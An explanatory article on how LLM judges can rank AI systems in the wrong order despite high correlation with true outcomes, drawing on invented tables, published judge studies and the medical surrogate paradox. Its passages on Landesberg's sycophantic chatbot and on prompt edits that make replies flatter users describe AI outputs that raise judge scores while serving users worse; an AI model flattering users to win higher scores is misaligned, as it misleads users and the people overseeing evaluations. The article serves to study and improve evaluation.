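# Preference inversion in judge-based evaluation: when a higher judge score predicts a worse outcome

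## What it means for a judge to rank in the wrong direction

In judge-based evaluation, a language model grades the outputs of other AI systems. Developers rely on it to choose between models, prompts and settings when human grading would take too long or cost too much. Preference inversion occurs when the worse output or system gets the higher grade. This can happen even when the grades track quality closely, as an invented example shows. Two systems, A and B, each answer an easy, a medium and a hard prompt.

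| Prompt | System | Judge score (0–100) | True outcome (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90 | 0.95 |
| Easy | B | 92 | 0.90 |
| Medium | A | 70 | 0.70 |
| Medium | B | 73 | 0.64 |
| Hard | A | 40 | 0.35 |
| Hard | B | 44 | 0.30 |

The judge scores B higher than A on every prompt, even though A has the better true outcome each time. B's average judge score is 69.7 and A's is 66.7, while A's average outcome is 0.667 and B's is 0.613. Yet the correlation between judge score and true outcome across the six rows is 0.98, high enough that most teams would go ahead and use the judge. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the judge telling easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help anyone choose between A and B.

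A *system* is one configuration under comparison (model, prompt, settings, tools), so A and B could be two companies' models or one model with a single line of its prompt changed. The *judge* is the language model that grades the answers. It may grade them one at a time, as here, or read two and name the better one. Either way, it may or may not have a correct answer to compare against. The *judge score*, S, is the number or verdict it gives. The *true outcome*, Y, is the result the evaluation should predict, such as whether the answer is correct, whether an expert would approve it, or whether it solved the customer's problem.

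In practice, the last column of the table is mostly empty. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, explains that expert annotation is still the gold standard but is slow and expensive, which limits how many outputs can be graded. It adds that the older automatic metrics measure similarity of wording, which is a poor guide to medical correctness. So a team pays for trusted measurements of the true outcome on a small sample of outputs and uses the judge to score the rest. These measurements are called *reference labels*, or oracle labels in some papers.

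Reference labels sometimes measure the wrong thing. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a judge score 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval dataset, which three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. The judge's correlation averaged 0.55 with the experts and was 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, and each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied with the article being summarized and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. A team with only the crowdworkers' labels could not have ranked the dataset's 16 systems with any judge.

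### How teams check a judge

Teams usually test a judge by measuring its agreement with people. This test goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) still describes that comparison as standard practice. Teams mostly use four statistics, and the results in the table's six rows differ greatly depending on which one a team picks.

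Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots outcome against score:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²]

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is called the *pooled correlation* when it is computed over all outputs of all systems and prompts together, as in the table. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on marking answers against a reference answer and set a threshold of 0.80, which 36 of them passed. Judges do worse on less clear-cut tasks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports values between 0.40 and 0.75 for seven judges on SummEval. The judge in the table has a pooled correlation of 0.98, which would look exceptional by either standard.

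Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree. It is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered oppositely. The six outputs make 15 pairs. The judge and the outcome order 12 of them the same way and three oppositely, so tau is 0.6, which looks like fairly good agreement. But the three opposite pairs are the three comparisons of A with B on the same prompt. The two system averages make only one pair, which the judge and the outcome order oppositely, so tau for the averages is −1.

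Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same label. Among the 13 healthcare studies for which Li and colleagues tabulate it, the median is 0.83. It flatters a judge when one label is very common, because two graders who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. One study in the healthcare review had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about half the items.

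With a pass mark of 60 for the judge and 0.5 for the outcome, the two agree on all six rows of the table, so percent agreement is 100 and kappa is 1. But for each of the three prompts in the same data, they disagree about which of the two answers is better.

Han and colleagues also argue that correlation is not enough, for a different reason. A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's and still be consistently too harsh. In their illustration, a judge that marks everything 0.3 points low has an r of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. This harshness matters when deciding whether a system is good enough to release, but it doesn't affect a ranking, because taking the same amount off every system's score leaves the order unchanged. A ranking is distorted when the judge's average error differs between systems, which is called *system-dependent bias*, and a good kappa does not rule that out.

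Validating a judge on system averages only partly guards against wrong-direction rankings. *FindLink* (2026), which presents a system for assessing connections between scientific findings, reports a correlation of 0.958 between judge and human averages over 12 systems, with a typical gap of 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Human reviewers gave one of the 12, Hunyuan-7B, an average of 3.48, while the judge gave it 2.25. If people rated a competitor 3.0 and the judge scored it lower by the typical 0.35, the judge would give it 2.65 and rank it above Hunyuan-7B, although people rated it lower.

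### Three things that go by the name of inversion

Landesberg (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, uses the term in a broad sense and puts it first in a list of three failures of judge-based evaluation. Landesberg's complaint is that teams treat S as if it were Y. Without *calibration*, which means learning from labelled outputs how to turn scores into predictions of the outcome, a higher S can predict a lower Y. The illustration is the sycophantic chatbot reply that opens with "You're absolutely right!", scores well on early metrics and turns out to be worth little to the user. Landesberg wrote a later version with Narayan, and it keeps the term. (Their experiments come up under the correction of numeric scores.)

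*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used the phrase "preference inversion" earlier and more narrowly, to mean a single comparison in which the judge and the human pick opposite winners. A GPT-4.1 judge produced 1,102 inversions and picked the same winner as the human in 2,298 comparisons. The inversion count includes disagreements caused by systematic error, chance and voters' unusual tastes, so it does not show on its own that any system is ranked in the wrong place.

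Landesberg's broader usage covers at least three situations, and they call for different checks.

One form of preference inversion is a score curve that falls over part of its range. The curve plots the average true outcome of the outputs at each score. It should rise throughout, but it may rise up to a score of 85 and then dip because the highest scores go to padded or flattering answers. This kind of inversion concerns individual outputs, and it can occur even when only one system is being judged. It hurts a team that generates ten candidate answers and sends the customer the one that scores highest.

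In the table, the outcome rises with the score within each system. A plot of all six points zigzags, however, because the outcome falls at each step from an A answer to the B answer just above it in score. A dip in a pooled plot can therefore come from mixing systems that the judge treats differently, as well as from the judge mishandling that range of scores.

The table does show a reversed order of system averages, because A has a higher mean outcome than B but a lower mean score. This inversion matters most to anyone who publishes a ranking or uses one to decide what to buy. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, contains what may be a real case. On one of its sets of exercises, the judge ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first of twelve models with 69.3 points out of 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seventh with 56.1. Human graders gave Opus 62.7 and DeepSeek 77.6, the highest human mark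 for any of the models. But the human mark for DeepSeek is based on four gradings and the one for Opus on eight, while the judge scored 15 answers from each, so part of the disagreement may come from which answers the humans graded. The disagreement is a good reason to label more outputs before trusting either order.

A change to a system can also raise its score while worsening its outcome. Suppose a team edits system A's prompt so that replies agree with the user and end on a warm note. Scores go up, but fewer users get their problem solved. If B is the edited version, the table describes this case exactly, and the arithmetic is the same as for reversed averages. The difference is that the team made B, or picked it out of fifty variants, because it raised the score. A judge's good record on last year's systems is weaker evidence here, since nobody built those systems with that judge's scores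 in mind. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox, a surrogate being any easier measurement that stands in for the true outcome. Landesberg's sycophantic chatbot fits best here.

### Noise is a different problem

Many judges are noisy. The same answer may get 71 today and 68 tomorrow, and with few prompts that alone can put the worse system on top. What noise cannot do is put it on top on average. Write the score of an output from system k as

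S = q + bₖ + e

where q is the score the output deserves, bₖ is the judge's bias for or against that system, and e is random error that averages zero. As the number of prompts grows, the gap between the average scores of A and B settles at

(q̄_A − q̄_B) + (b_A − b_B)

The random error is gone, and so is any harshness the judge applies equally to all systems, because it cancels when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. The judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order when its bias favours the worse system by more than the difference in their quality.

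If A's three answers in the table set the scale for what each outcome deserves, B's answers deserve about 62 on average but get nearly 70. A should lead by roughly 4.5 points, but the judge overscores B by roughly 7.5, so B wins by 3. Suppose each score also has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three prompts, the standard error of the gap is about 8 points, and a careful analyst would not name a winner. With 200 prompts of the same kind, the standard error falls to 1, so B's lead is three standard errors from zero and looks like a solid finding, even though B is the worse system.

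Both problems appear in an experiment in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). Han and Kim had five judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and examined 23 pairs of systems for which human votes clearly favored one system. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human order reliably on 22 of the pairs. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably reproduce the human order on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. On some of those 16 pairs, its verdicts favored the wrong system, so more verdicts would only make the wrong order look more certain. On the others, its verdicts were too evenly split for samples of that size to establish a reliable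 order.

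## How a high correlation can coexist with a reversed ranking

A high correlation between judge score and true outcome does not rule out system-dependent bias, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the judge gives numeric scores on the same scale as the outcome, so that the score an output deserves is simply Y. Over many outputs, the gap between the average scores of A and B is then

S̄_B − S̄_A = (Ȳ_B − Ȳ_A) + (b_B − b_A)

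where b is the judge's bias for or against a system, as before. The correlation between S and Y appears nowhere in this equation, so a high one does not stop the difference in bias from outweighing the true gap.

Another invented example has two systems with equal numbers of outputs. Within each system, the true outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

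| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true outcome | 0 | −0.2 |
| Judge's bias | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mean judge score | 0 | +0.3 |

B is worse by 0.2, and the judge puts it ahead by 0.3. To get the pooled correlation, note that pooling two groups of equal size adds a quarter of the squared gap between their means to the variance within the groups. The covariance works the same way, with the product of the two gaps in place of the square:

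Var(Y) = 1 + 0.2²/4 = 1.01

Var(S) = 1 + 0.5² + 0.3²/4 = 1.2725

Cov(S, Y) = 1 + (−0.2)(0.3)/4 = 0.985

r = 0.985 / √(1.01 × 1.2725) ≈ 0.87

The reversal contributes −0.015 to the covariance, while the spread of good and bad outputs within each system contributes 1. If the judge had no bias, the correlation would be about 0.90. The bias that puts the wrong system first lowers it by less than 0.03, which would be easy to miss in a validation study.

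Removing the judge's noise doesn't correct the ranking either. If the bias remains, the correlation within each system becomes exactly 1 and the pooled correlation rises to 0.97, but B's judge score is still 0.3 higher.

As in the earlier example with 200 prompts, a larger sample only makes the wrong order look more certain. With n independent outputs from each system, the judge's gap has a standard error of √(2.5/n), and the chance of picking the worse system follows from that:

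| Outputs per system | Chance of picking B if the judge is unbiased | Chance of picking B with the bias above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 83% |
| 100 | 10% | 97% |
| 400 | 0.6% | 99.99% |

### Positive correlations do not chain

Even when higher scores correlate with better outcomes, B's higher scores don't guarantee that B has better outcomes. People who validate a judge by correlation usually assume that they do.

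To see why, let M be 1 for an output of B and 0 for an output of A. M correlates with S at some value a, which is positive because B scores higher. S correlates with Y at b, the pooled correlation. The team wants the sign of the third correlation, between M and Y. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves how far that third correlation can move once the first two are fixed. Rescale all three quantities to mean 0 and variance 1, then split M and Y into a part that S predicts and a remainder:

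M = aS + √(1 − a²) · U

Y = bS + √(1 − b²) · V

U and V have variance 1 and no correlation with S. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

corr(M, Y) = ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] · corr(U, V)

The values of a and b put no limit on corr(U, V), which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. In the worst case it is −1, and the right-hand side is then positive only if a²b² > (1 − a²)(1 − b²). That simplifies to

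a² + b² > 1

The tutorial *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the same rule and adds that the sign is unknown when the two squares sum to 1 or less.

U is the part of system membership that the score does not explain, and V is the part of the outcome that it does not explain. They are negatively correlated when, among outputs with the same score, B's turn out worse than A's, as happens when the judge is biased in B's favour.

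In the example, a is 0.13 and b is 0.87, so their squares sum to about 0.77. The third correlation could lie anywhere between −0.38 and 0.61, and its actual value is −0.10. A team that knows only a and b can conclude only that B is, on average, between 0.8 standard deviations worse than A and 1.5 better. To guarantee that B is better, b would have to exceed √(1 − 0.133²), or about 0.99.

That demand depends on how far apart the judge puts the two systems. If the judge's lead is d, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a system, then the pooled correlation must exceed 1/√(1 + d²/4):

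| Judge's lead (standard deviations) | Pooled correlation needed to guarantee the order |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.27 (the example) | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.707 |

A judge that just passes the 0.80 threshold in *Judge's Verdict* is therefore guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only when it scores them more than 1.5 standard deviations apart. Two versions of one prompt will rarely differ that much, and when two systems do, a team can usually see which is better without a judge.

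Two positive correlations make a positive third one more likely, even when they don't guarantee it. The LessWrong post shows that the third correlation averages ab when the three variables point in random directions, which is the best argument against requiring a guarantee. But in the example ab is only 0.12, and a correlation of just −0.24 between the remainders U and V cancels it. The averaging also assumes that one knows nothing else about the variables, as the post's author concedes in a reply to a comment. Teams usually know more. If B writes longer answers and the judge tends to reward length, they have a specific reason to expect U and V to correlate negatively.

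### When the judge gives right-or-wrong verdicts

Many judges only accept or reject an answer. Their errors come in two kinds, so one bias term no longer describes them. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share p of a system's answers is correct, the judge reports a pass rate of

p̃ = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

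The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that slip through.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what happens when a team at a company such as Spotify, Schultzberg's employer, uses such a judge to compare an old version of a product with a new one. Call the old system 0 and the new one 1. If the judge is equally accurate on both, subtracting the two pass rates gives

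p̃₁ − p̃₀ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

The factor in front is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If the judge beats chance, equal error rates shrink the gap but do not change its sign. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.85, and a true gain of 2.0 points is measured as 1.7.

Now let the accuracy differ. Adding and subtracting the pass rate that the new system would get from the old system's judge accuracy splits the gap into two parts:

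p̃₁ − p̃₀ = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)(p₁ − p₀) + [(Se₁ − Se₀) p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀)(1 − p₁)]

The first part is the shrunken true gap. The bracket is the verdict version of the difference in bias, and the order reverses when the bracket has the opposite sign to the first part and is larger. (Schultzberg assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant across tasks for each system, so the formula describes averages and would need refining if the judge did much worse on some kinds of task.)

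Schultzberg's example has a new system that gets 65 percent of its answers right, against 63 percent for the old one. The judge is three percentage points less sensitive to the new system's outputs, perhaps because it dislikes their style. Per 10,000 answers, the counts are:

| | Old system | New system, equal accuracy | New system, sensitivity 3 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
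| Correct answers accepted | 5,670 | 5,850 | 5,655 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 185 | 175 | 175 |
| Measured pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 points has become a measured loss of 0.25 points. A sensitivity deficit of just over 2.6 points would have been enough to turn the gain into a loss.

The usual agreement statistics look good throughout. The judge agrees with the truth on 91 percent of the pooled answers from the old system and the last column, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

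A difference in specificity can also reverse the ranking, by making a worse system score higher. Suppose the new system is really 2.0 points worse, with 61 percent correct, and its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge rejects 90 percent of them instead of 95. Its measured pass rate then rises by 0.25 points. The formula weights a difference in specificity by the share of wrong answers, so this error matters most on hard tasks. On a benchmark where the new system fails 80 percent of the time, the same five-point drop in specificity adds 4 points to its measured pass rate. On an easy benchmark, a difference in sensitivity has a larger effect.

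Noise can hide the problem in small samples. In another of Schultzberg's cases, the old system gets 60 percent of tasks right, the true gain is 1.6 points, and the sensitivity deficit is again 3 points. With 1,000 tasks per system, the measured change is negative in 58 percent of comparisons, which is close to chance. With 100,000, the same calculation gives about 99 percent.

Schultzberg shows that the bracket can never exceed the larger of the two accuracy differences. If a team has no separate accuracy figures for the two systems and knows only that neither difference is above 3 points, a measured loss of 0.25 is compatible with anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2. That makes the measurement nearly useless for choosing between the systems.

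### The surrogate paradox in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem decades before anyone used a language model as a judge, and patients died as a result. Drug trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks take years and need many patients. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and infer a drug's effect on health from its effect on the surrogate.

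*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes the best-known failure, which concerns irregular heartbeats. Ventricular arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed it effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although no trial had yet tested whether suppressing the arrhythmia prevented deaths.

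The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Its design favored the surrogate. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* explains that the investigators randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats one of the drugs could suppress, then gave them either that drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early, after 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

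The misleading correlation was real, but it came from comparing patients who had many extra beats with patients who had few. The decision about the drugs depended on comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A judge's pooled correlation has the same weakness, because it comes mostly from comparing good outputs with bad ones, while the decision requires comparing systems.

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." They argue that for a surrogate to replace the true outcome, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. They describe four ways a correlated surrogate can fail to meet it. The surrogate may not be on the causal path of the disease. The disease may have several causal paths, and the treatment may act only on the one that runs through the surrogate, or only on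 those that bypass it. Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease, such as an unexpected toxic effect, which they consider the most important of the four. They acknowledge that they can only speculate about which of these explains any particular case, including CAST.

Other heart drugs have shown the same pattern as those in CAST. Quinidine kept 50 percent of patients in normal heart rhythm after a year, compared with 25 percent without it, but raised mortality from 0.8 to 2.9 percent. Milrinone made failing hearts pump more blood, but in a large trial 29 percent of the patients who took it died, compared with 23 percent on placebo.

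Across 50 trials of diets, hormones and older drugs, treatment lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and overall mortality was 1 percent higher. A later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin reported a 25 percent fall in cholesterol and a 30 percent fall in total mortality. Lower cholesterol therefore predicted lower mortality correctly for simvastatin but not for the mixed group of other treatments, where mortality rose slightly. A judge's good record likewise applies only to the kinds of change it was tested on, so a team that validated its judge by swapping one model for another has learned little about how it handles prompt edits.

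This pattern seems to be common. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) observes that candidate surrogates usually pass when researchers compare individual patients, but less often when they compare treatments.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In their version, the treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate causes better outcomes rather than merely correlating with them, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They found that this could happen even with surrogates that met the formal definitions then in use, including one that goes back to Prentice and requires a surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. They proposed a stricter definition, the *consistent surrogate*, for which the paradox cannot arise.

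*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria for ruling out the paradox that can be tested on observed data. According to its abstract, earlier conditions could not be tested this way. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that a surrogate can pass the standard validation frameworks and still carry some risk of the paradox.

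VanderWeele (2013) took a more practical approach and, as *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports, proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. Each describes one route to the paradox:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else causes both?
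- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The third way this can happen is the least obvious, and it involves no side effect or hidden common cause. For example, a drug might raise a protective substance in the blood of 80 out of 100 patients, who already have plenty and gain nothing, and lower it in the other 20, who need it and get sicker. The drug raises the substance on average, and the substance is good for patients on average, yet the drug helps nobody and harms 20 people.

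### Which routes exist in judging

A high judge score doesn't make an answer correct, so Landesberg and Narayan treat the score S and the outcome Y as parallel measurements that each depend on the response the system produced. Blood pressure is different, because a drug can save a life by lowering it. If a team uses scores to choose which answer a customer sees, the scores do affect what happens to the customer, but they don't change the quality of any given answer. This difference between judge scores and blood pressure matters for all three routes.

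The judge's score does not influence the outcome, so every effect that a new system has on the outcome is a direct effect, one that bypasses the score. The useful question is whether the new system changes something that affects the outcome but that the score does not reflect, such as a wrong dosage in a fluent medical answer. The reverse problem also occurs, where a change affects the score without improving the outcome, as extra length may do. In the identity for numeric scores, both problems appear as a difference in bias.

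Confounding carries over most completely, because a judge's score never causes the outcome and all of the correlation between them comes from common causes. In medical studies, by contrast, researchers hope to find that the surrogate drives the outcome. For a judge, it therefore matters which common causes produce the correlation. Some are features of the answer that a better system would improve, such as correct reasoning. Another is the difficulty of the prompt, which no system can change and which cancels out when both systems answer the same prompts.

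VanderWeele's third route has no literal counterpart, since there are no outputs whose outcome depends on their score. Something close to it survives, though, and it can reverse a ranking even when the judge treats both systems identically. Suppose the judge's scale is stretched at the top:

| Prompt | System | True outcome | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A | 0.40 | 50 |
| Hard | B | 0.20 | 40 |
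| Easy | A | 0.90 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 0.95 | 95 |

The judge orders all four outputs correctly, so Kendall's tau is 1, and the pooled correlation is 0.98. A has the higher average outcome, 0.65 against 0.575, but B has the higher average score, 67.5 against 65. As in the drug example, the larger change in the surrogate comes with the smaller change in outcome. B scores 15 points higher than A on the easy prompt, where its outcome is only slightly better, and 10 points lower on the hard one, where its outcome is much worse.

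This kind of reversal is easier to repair than the others. Each score in the table corresponds to one outcome whichever system wrote the answer, so a team that learns the conversion from labelled outputs can recover the right order. With system-dependent bias, the same score corresponds to a better outcome for an answer from A than for one from B, so no single conversion can be right for both. In the example with the correlation of 0.87, the best-fitting straight line from score to outcome predicts that B is ahead by 0.23, but B is behind by 0.2.

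## Why a judge favours the worse system

System-dependent bias arises only when the judge rewards or penalises some feature of an answer by more than that feature affects the true outcome, and the two systems differ in how often their answers have that feature. If either condition fails, the bias is the same for both systems and the judge still ranks them in the correct order.

With position bias, a team can remove the second ingredient itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, the small judge Qwen 3 8B favoured one of the two positions by 69 percent to 31, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. If a team always put its new system in the favoured position, that system would win 69 percent of comparisons against an equally good rival, and a second run would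 give nearly the same result. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the bias, because each system then gets the favoured position equally often.

The other sources of bias are harder to remove, because they lie in the answers themselves.

### Shared origin

A judge may belong to the same model family as one of the systems it is comparing, or have been trained on similar data. The two will then tend to make the same mistakes, so the judge will accept errors it would have made too. Search is a good place to look for this, since ranking documents by relevance and grading their relevance are nearly the same task.

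Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, took 97 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations whose human assessors had graded passages for relevance. BM25, a keyword-matching method, fetched 100 passages for each query. Seven rankers based on language models reordered them, as did six "oracle" rankers built from the assessors' labels. One oracle sorted the passages perfectly by label, and the other five had deliberate errors, such as swapping the two best passages with the two worst. Gemini models then graded the passages afresh. The scores below are for the 2019 queries, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top.

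| Ranker | Score from human labels | Score from the Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no language model) | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Pairwise ranking with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
| Oracle with the two best and two worst swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | +0.070 |

By the human labels, the perfect oracle beats every language-model ranker. The three larger Gemini judges ranked the language-model ranker above the oracle in 39 of 42 comparisons (three judges, seven rankers, two years of queries). The same judges put the six oracles in roughly the right order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60 on the 2019 queries and 0.87 on the 2020 queries, so testing them only on oracles would not have revealed the problem. With all 14 rankers in the pool, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tau was 0.08 for 2019 and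 0.14 for 2020.

Balog and colleagues conclude that language-model judges favour language-model rankers, but the last column of the table suggests another reading. The judge raised the score of BM25, which contains no language model, about as much as it raised the scores of the language-model rankers. Only the oracles did not get this increase, and they had picked passages using the same labels that later produced their human scores, so any errors or quirks in those labels raised those scores. A second panel of human assessors would probably have marked the perfect oracle down as well. Equal gains may still hide some preference for the language-model rankers, because the scale stops at 1 and they had less room to gain than BM25. The reversal is real, but it is weak evidence that the judge would reverse the order of two systems that someone might deploy.

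A smaller result in the same data is closer to a practical choice, because people often choose between similar systems based on small differences. Two of the rankers used the same pairwise method, one with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other with an older model, FLAN-UL2. Under the human labels, the Gemini version scored 0.013 higher in 2019 and 0.019 lower in 2020, and neither gap was statistically significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, it scored higher in both years, by 0.019 and 0.016, and both gaps were significant. With Gemini 1.5 Flash itself as the judge, the lead grew to 0.047 and 0.028.

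Shared writing style seems to matter less, at least in this setting. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in a balanced sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals. Rewriting the passages in the perfect oracle's lists changed the oracle's score from 0.883 to 0.868 in one year and from 0.818 to 0.825 in the other. Neither change was significant.

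### Self-preference, and how much of it is real

Self-preference, a judge model's bias toward its own answers, is the extreme case of shared origin. Many studies have reported it, usually by counting how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is the worse one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in that count. If the judge's own answer is wrong, the question was probably hard for it, and a judge that is out of its depth will often vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Their remedy is a control group. They take the questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, swap in a losing answer from a different model, and ask the judge to vote again. The corrected self-preference is

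(votes for its own losing answer) − (votes for another model's losing answer)

where both terms are average probabilities over the same questions. Across 37,448 queries, the correction removed 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

Confusion that affects every system's wrong answers equally leaves their order unchanged, as equal error rates do. Only the confusion that remains after the correction differs between systems, so only that part can change the ranking.

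That remainder varies widely between judges, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Left after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, coding (MBPP+) | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
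| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries. Negative values like this lower the average, which can therefore understate the bias of a judge such as Llama 3.3 70B. The correction also changes which judges look risky. On the coding task, Qwen2.5 72B had the third-lowest raw rate of 11 models but the highest corrected rate.

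Suppose Llama 3.3 70B judges its own answers and those of an equally good rival against the same reference model, and each system loses on 30 percent of questions. If Llama treats both systems' winning answers alike, the extra 23.3 points on its own losing answers add 0.30 × 23.3, or about 7 points, to its win rate. That would put it ahead of a rival with a true lead of 5 points.

The evidence is limited because these judges are a generation or more old and some of the larger effects rest on few questions (58 for Llama on general knowledge). For translation, truthfulness and other open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which answer was worse, so any error those models share with the judge would go undetected. Asking the judge to reason step by step before voting lowered corrected self-preference in some cases but raised it for the Qwen models.

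### Length and formatting

The best-known complaint about judges is that they favour verbose answers. A longer answer covers more points and looks more thorough, so a judge that rewards this will prefer whichever system writes more. According to Norman and colleagues, work from 2023 attributed 20 to 40 percent of the variation in verdicts to style and length.

Their own measurements, from March and April 2026, are far lower. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. The highest of the 21 correlations was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 were below 0.005. If the verdict is scored as 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, a correlation of 0.010 means that one extra standard deviation of length raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, which would reverse only a very close comparison.

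Still, the measure doesn't hold quality fixed. If the longer answers on MT-Bench were also somewhat better, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a value near zero would mean the judge was penalising length. The correlations are also oddly small. With 2,391 independent comparisons, sampling error alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, twice the largest value in the study. All 21 judges saw the same comparisons, so their errors are not independent, but it would help to confirm that the measure detects a length preference when one exists.

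Norman and colleagues warn against generalising. They used one set of grading instructions for pairwise comparison, on one dataset, and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They did not test the effect of headings, bullet points or a confident tone. A length preference could easily return in a different setup, such as numeric scoring under a rubric that rewards "completeness".

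So length should no longer be the first cause to suspect, at least for recent judges with plain pairwise instructions, but it is the easiest to check. A team can shorten the answers without removing content and see whether the scores change.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

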